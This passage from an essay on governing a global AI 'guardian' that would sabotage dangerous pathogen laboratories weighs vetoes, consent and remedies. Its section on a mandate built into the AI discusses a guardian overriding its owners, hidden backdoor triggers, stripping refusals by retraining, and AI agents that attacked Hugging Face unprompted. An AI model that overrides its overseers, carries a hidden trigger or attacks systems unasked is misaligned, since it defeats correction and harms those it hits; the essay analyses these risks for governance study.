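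Suppose the guardian wrecks a laboratory's computers and the inspectors find that the laboratory was making an ordinary vaccine. The laboratory would receive compensation from the deposit, and the coalition would have a reason to be careful next time. But penalties for mistakes make doing nothing more tempting. In the mosquito variant the controllers gain nothing by acting, so even a small chance of a penalty could persuade them to stay out. Buchanan and Keohane would punish states that oppose a justified action, but not states that never propose one. A guardian makes this gap easier to close, because it could record what it detected and when. Reviewers with access to those records could ask why the coalition did nothing.

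*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply in the same journal, objects that Buchanan and Keohane do not show how a state becomes liable to attack for aggression that others merely expect. This is a serious objection to bombing an army that has not moved. It is a weaker objection to sabotaging a laboratory where people are already making a weapon, since criminal law punishes conspiracies and attempts, and wrecking a computer need not hurt anybody. It would be serious again if the guardian acted on a forecast about people who had not started making a weapon.

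### Acting without the host's consent

A guardian can break into a group's computers without anyone's permission, but the group will still have its samples and know how to start again. Somebody has to arrest the members and destroy the samples, which may require the host government's permission. If that government regards the break-in as an attack, it may do neither. The guardian would then have delayed the group by a few months, and the group would have learned to keep its work offline.

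A whole coalition can also suffer if other states think it has no right to act. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane are sceptical of a coalition of democracies that would authorise interventions when the Security Council did not, an idea they had proposed as a fallback in 2004. States that rejected the coalition's authority could close their airspace to it and press their allies to do the same. Nationalists in powerful autocracies could grow stronger, those countries might form new alliances, and cooperation on trade and climate could suffer. They note that China had reacted extremely negatively to the idea. A global mandate therefore does not logically require consent, but a guardian's job would get harder if it did without consent everywhere.

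### What would give outsiders a reason to accept

Outsiders might have good reason to accept a guardian even if no court can ever enforce its trust, as people accept many flawed institutions. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) calls an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, whether or not people believe that it does. The paper rejects three simple tests of this right. Requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies means more, but a weak democracy may have no practical choice but to join, and democratic governments answer to their own citizens rather than to the foreigners their decisions affect. Global democracy would need a worldwide political community, which does not exist.

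In place of these tests, they propose that an institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and must behave roughly as it claims to. It must also give outsiders enough information to judge it and to debate whom it should answer to. They treat these as matters of degree rather than strict conditions.

A guardian that stopped pandemics would do very well on benefits, especially for countries with few hospitals, but worse on behaving as it claims. Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate if its own procedures predictably defeat its stated goals, and a guardian "for everyone" whose owners can each use a veto to shield their own laboratories fits that description. They allow exceptions when the alternative is grim, no better institution is within reach, and the flawed one has the means and the will to correct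 itself. A coalition could therefore defend the veto for a while, but it would have to show that it was trying to narrow the veto.

The guardian would also have to answer to the right people. Accountability requires standards, information, and somebody who can impose a cost when the standards are not met. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mostly to its largest donors. In the same way, the nine founders that "Intelsat for AGI" proposes could supervise their guardian scrupulously while Kenya learned nothing. Full transparency is difficult because publishing how the guardian found one laboratory would teach the next group how to hide. Inspectors from outside the coalition could instead see the details in confidence and publish their verdict, which would be much better than giving outsiders no information.

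Buchanan and Keohane conclude that the Security Council is legitimate but has no exclusive right to authorise humanitarian intervention, because it has repeatedly failed to act, no court reviews its decisions, and its permanent members face few consequences for their vetoes. Others may therefore try to build something better, if it has a reasonable chance of working and a low risk of making things worse. A coalition that forbade anyone else to build a guardian would be claiming a similar exclusive right, and on their reasoning it would lose that right if it kept leaving outsiders unprotected. But a second guardian is more dangerous than a second Security Council, because the two guardians could break into each other's laboratories. The low-risk condition might well rule out a second guardian, leaving outsiders with a failing guardian and no acceptable replacement.

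### The objection that nobody should rule others for their own good

A stronger objection, which applies even to a guardian that never makes a mistake, is that people subject to a power should share in controlling it. A trustee who decides for competent adults treats them as children. Benvenisti argues similarly that global justice measures, such as taxes that send money to the poor or human rights that foreigners enforce on their behalf, still treat them as objects rather than agents. He repeats C. S. Lewis's warning that a tyranny exercised sincerely for its victims' good may be the worst kind. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that people outside the coalition lack freedom as long as those who control the guardian could interfere with them at will, even if they never did.

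Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor based on a fair agreement. He thinks people in different countries would need a common legal order that eroded much of their sovereignty only if they depended on one another so heavily that they could not otherwise treat one another justly, and that they do not yet depend on one another that much. This is probably right about most policy, but it is less convincing about an airborne pathogen, since a careless laboratory in Berlin can kill people in Lagos within weeks. Such a pathogen is the danger that best justifies a global guardian, and it is also the strongest reason to share control of that guardian.

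A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient without asking because there is no time to wait. The same reason justifies a guardian breaking into a laboratory days before a release. It does not justify excluding outsiders from decisions about what counts as a catastrophe, who the inspectors are or how the mandate can be amended, because the coalition would make these over months or years, when outsiders could be consulted. The objection therefore gives outsiders a strong claim to help write the rules, but not to approve each operation. Benvenisti's trusteeship requires giving them a similar voice.

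### A catastrophe in the making inside a controlling state

Suppose the dangerous laboratory is in a nuclear-armed state that helps to control the guardian. If a private group runs the laboratory, the state's veto does little harm, because the government will usually want the laboratory closed too. But a government that runs the laboratory itself will veto any action against it, so the mandate has no effect when a controlling state is itself the danger.

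This would not be new. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts, but it then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Removing a great power's veto also carries a risk, because the state might then refuse to join. Suppose that 100 dangerous projects appear over several decades. Eighty are outside the state, 15 belong to private groups inside it, and 5 belong to its government. With a veto, the guardian stops 95. Without one, it stops all 100 if the state joins, but only 80 if the state stays out, because breaking into a hostile nuclear state is too risky. Removing the veto therefore stops 5 more projects if the state joins and 15 fewer if it does not, so it is worth doing only if the chance of the state joining without a veto is above 15 in 20, or 75 per cent.

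Suppose that each government project is ten times as dangerous as a private one, since governments have more money and better secrecy. Dropping the veto then gains the equivalent of 50 and still risks 15, so the threshold falls to 15 in 65, or about 23 per cent. Someone who mainly fears private groups should therefore accept the veto, while someone who mainly fears governments should drop it and risk losing a member. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a state which stayed out would build its own guardian, which might police its private groups well but would start a rivalry.

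Great powers have occasionally joined treaties that give them no veto. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. But no member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, and the American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. The great powers may have accepted the rule partly because they did not expect anyone to use it.

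A coalition of democracies might not even try to apply a global mandate to its own members. According to Buchanan and Keohane, the draft treaty for a "concert of democracies" would have committed members not to use force against one another, so the states that intervened elsewhere would have been exempt from intervention themselves. A guardian run on the same terms would serve an alliance that also polices outsiders, and its mandate would no longer be global.

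The best defence of an exemption is still that it prevents wars. Inis Claude, the theorist of collective security, compared the veto to a fuse, which breaks an electrical circuit to prevent something worse. A veto with that purpose should block only dangerous actions, which is another reason for it to cover break-ins but not published warnings.

### A mandate built into the AI

The UN has no army of its own, so its mandate depends on governments that may refuse to fight. A guardian would carry out most of its own operations, so its builders could train it to follow its mandate and to refuse any owner's order that fell outside it. AI companies already do something like this when they train models to follow written principles and to decline certain requests from paying customers.

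Such a guardian would be most useful for preventing misuse by its owners. If they all voted to copy the files of Kenya's finance ministry, it would refuse. To misuse it, they would have to deceive it, for example by planting evidence that the ministry was hiding a pathogen, and that is harder than winning a vote. The guardian would also have to be reliable, unlike the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

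A guardian that acted against its controllers' objections would be much riskier than one that only refused their orders. To close the gap that the veto leaves, it would have to enter a controlling state's laboratory over that state's objection. But if a guardian overrides its owners whenever it judges them wrong, they cannot correct it when its own judgment is wrong. Few governments would knowingly build such a guardian, and outsiders should not want one either.

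A less drastic design would let a controller block a break-in but not stop the guardian from sharing its evidence. If France vetoed action against a French laboratory, the guardian would automatically send what it had found to outside inspectors. France might try to prevent this by switching the guardian off, so the guardian could also send the inspectors a short signed message every hour, and they would know something was wrong if the messages stopped.

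All of these designs last only as long as the owners leave them alone. In the default arrangement that Forethought describes, an AGI project's board could change the AI's principles later. The legal theorist Michel Troper, whom Benvenisti quotes, writes that "self-limitations are not real limitation". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, but he could expect his sailors to release him. Retraining is also easy. Researchers have removed the refusals from existing models with small amounts of further training. The owners could also leave the guardian untouched and train a second AI without the mandate.

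Outsiders would need to check what the guardian was trained to do, whether the system now running is the same one, and whether another exists. The second is the easiest to check. Inspectors can compute a short digital fingerprint from the weights when the treaty takes effect and compare it with a later one, since changing even one number in the weights changes the fingerprint. But legitimate improvements also change it, so every update would need a new inspection, and without updates the guardian would soon fall behind the people it was meant to stop.

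Finding out what it was trained to do is harder. A builder could train in a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes the guardian ignore its mandate, and inspectors who did not know the phrase would probably never find it, even if they tested thousands of situations. They would do better to watch the training from the beginning, but the builder would have to let them in before the guardian exists.

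Examining one system cannot prove that there is no second. Inspectors would have to monitor the large data centres of every controlling state, and they could still miss a copy running on a few chips. An outsider could reasonably trust a built-in mandate to stop a hasty abuse or a rogue official, but it offers much less protection against a government with a year to prepare.

### Comparing the remedies

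Seven other remedies would each make a global mandate under partial control easier to defend. The table rates their likely effects, assuming each controller keeps its veto unless the remedy changes that.

| Remedy | Would controllers keep the promise? | Would outsiders have more reason to accept it? | Does it help when a controlling state is the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow triggers | More likely, as there are fewer risky operations | Yes, though it protects them against less | No |
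| Consent of the host state, given in advance | More likely, as there are fewer confrontations | Yes | Only if controllers sign too |
| Seats for outsiders | Little change | Somewhat | A little, as secrets are harder to keep |
| Vetoes for outsiders | Less likely, as more operations fail | Yes for states with a veto, less for those that need help | No |
| Outside inspection | Less likely to join, but more likely to comply | Yes | Yes, if inspectors can enter controlling states |
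| Expiry dates | More likely to join | Yes, if the guardian really stops | Only at renewal |
| Enlargement | More likely, as costs are shared | Yes for the new members | No, and it can make things worse |

Narrow triggers work best when outsiders can observe them. Buchanan and Keohane would not let "creeping authoritarianism" trigger an intervention, because nobody could be certain when it had happened, whereas a violent coup is easy to recognise. For a guardian, "a pathogen engineered to spread between people" is a better trigger than "a threat to humanity". A list of narrow triggers would miss dangers its drafters had not imagined, so the coalition would need a way to add to it, and outsiders would want a say in that.

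The idea of consent in advance comes from the precommitment regimes that Buchanan and Keohane preferred to a coalition of democracies. A fragile democracy would sign a contract authorising chosen states to intervene if violence broke out that it could not control. A legitimate government could revoke the contract at any time, but plotters who had seized power could not. Nine of the fifteen Security Council members could also annul it, and no member could veto the annulment. In the same way, Kenya could authorise the guardian to enter any private laboratory in Kenya that was making a self-spreading pathogen, and Kenyan police would then be ready to help. A corrupt minister might revoke the authorisation after a warning, so the contract would need a notice period of perhaps a month, which is a real loss of sovereignty.

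This would not constrain a government that ran the laboratory itself, since such a government would never sign. The controllers could at least bind themselves by the same contract. A coalition might adopt the rule that no member may vote to send the guardian abroad unless that member has authorised the guardian to act at home. Germany might agree, but the United States probably would not, and the other members would then have to choose between keeping the rule and keeping the United States in the coalition.

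Seats without vetoes would give outsiders a voice and early information, which is more than most of them have now. Each added veto, however, makes it more likely that an operation is blocked. If each of five states with a veto independently blocks one operation in twenty, 77 per cent go ahead. With fifteen such states, only 46 per cent do. If two objections are needed to block an operation, fifteen states let about 83 per cent through. Requiring two objections would also stop a state from protecting itself alone. In practice states vote in blocs, so a great power would usually find another state to object with it, but it would have to ask for help in public.

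Outside inspection is the only remedy on the list that could uncover a danger inside a controlling state without that state's cooperation at the time. Ryan, who objected to a closed coalition of democracies, wants designers to borrow methods from arms control that work even between rivals who distrust each other. But inspectors who can find a hidden pathogen will also see other military secrets, so the states with the most to hide would be the least willing to let them in.

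An expiry date, like the one in "Intelsat for AGI", lets states join without committing permanently. Its effect depends on what happens if the members cannot agree to renew the mandate. If the guardian switches off, every member whose consent is needed can threaten to end everyone's protection, and a group with a pathogen can wait for the deadline. If it keeps running on the old terms, the controllers have no reason to offer outsiders anything. A better rule might let defensive functions such as warnings and software repairs continue, while ending the power to break into other states' computers.

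Enlarging the coalition is the most direct answer to outsiders' complaint that they have no say, because it gives new members a share of control. But any new member that receives a veto can block action against itself. If every state joined with a veto, control would no longer be partial, and the guardian could not act against any government without that government's consent.
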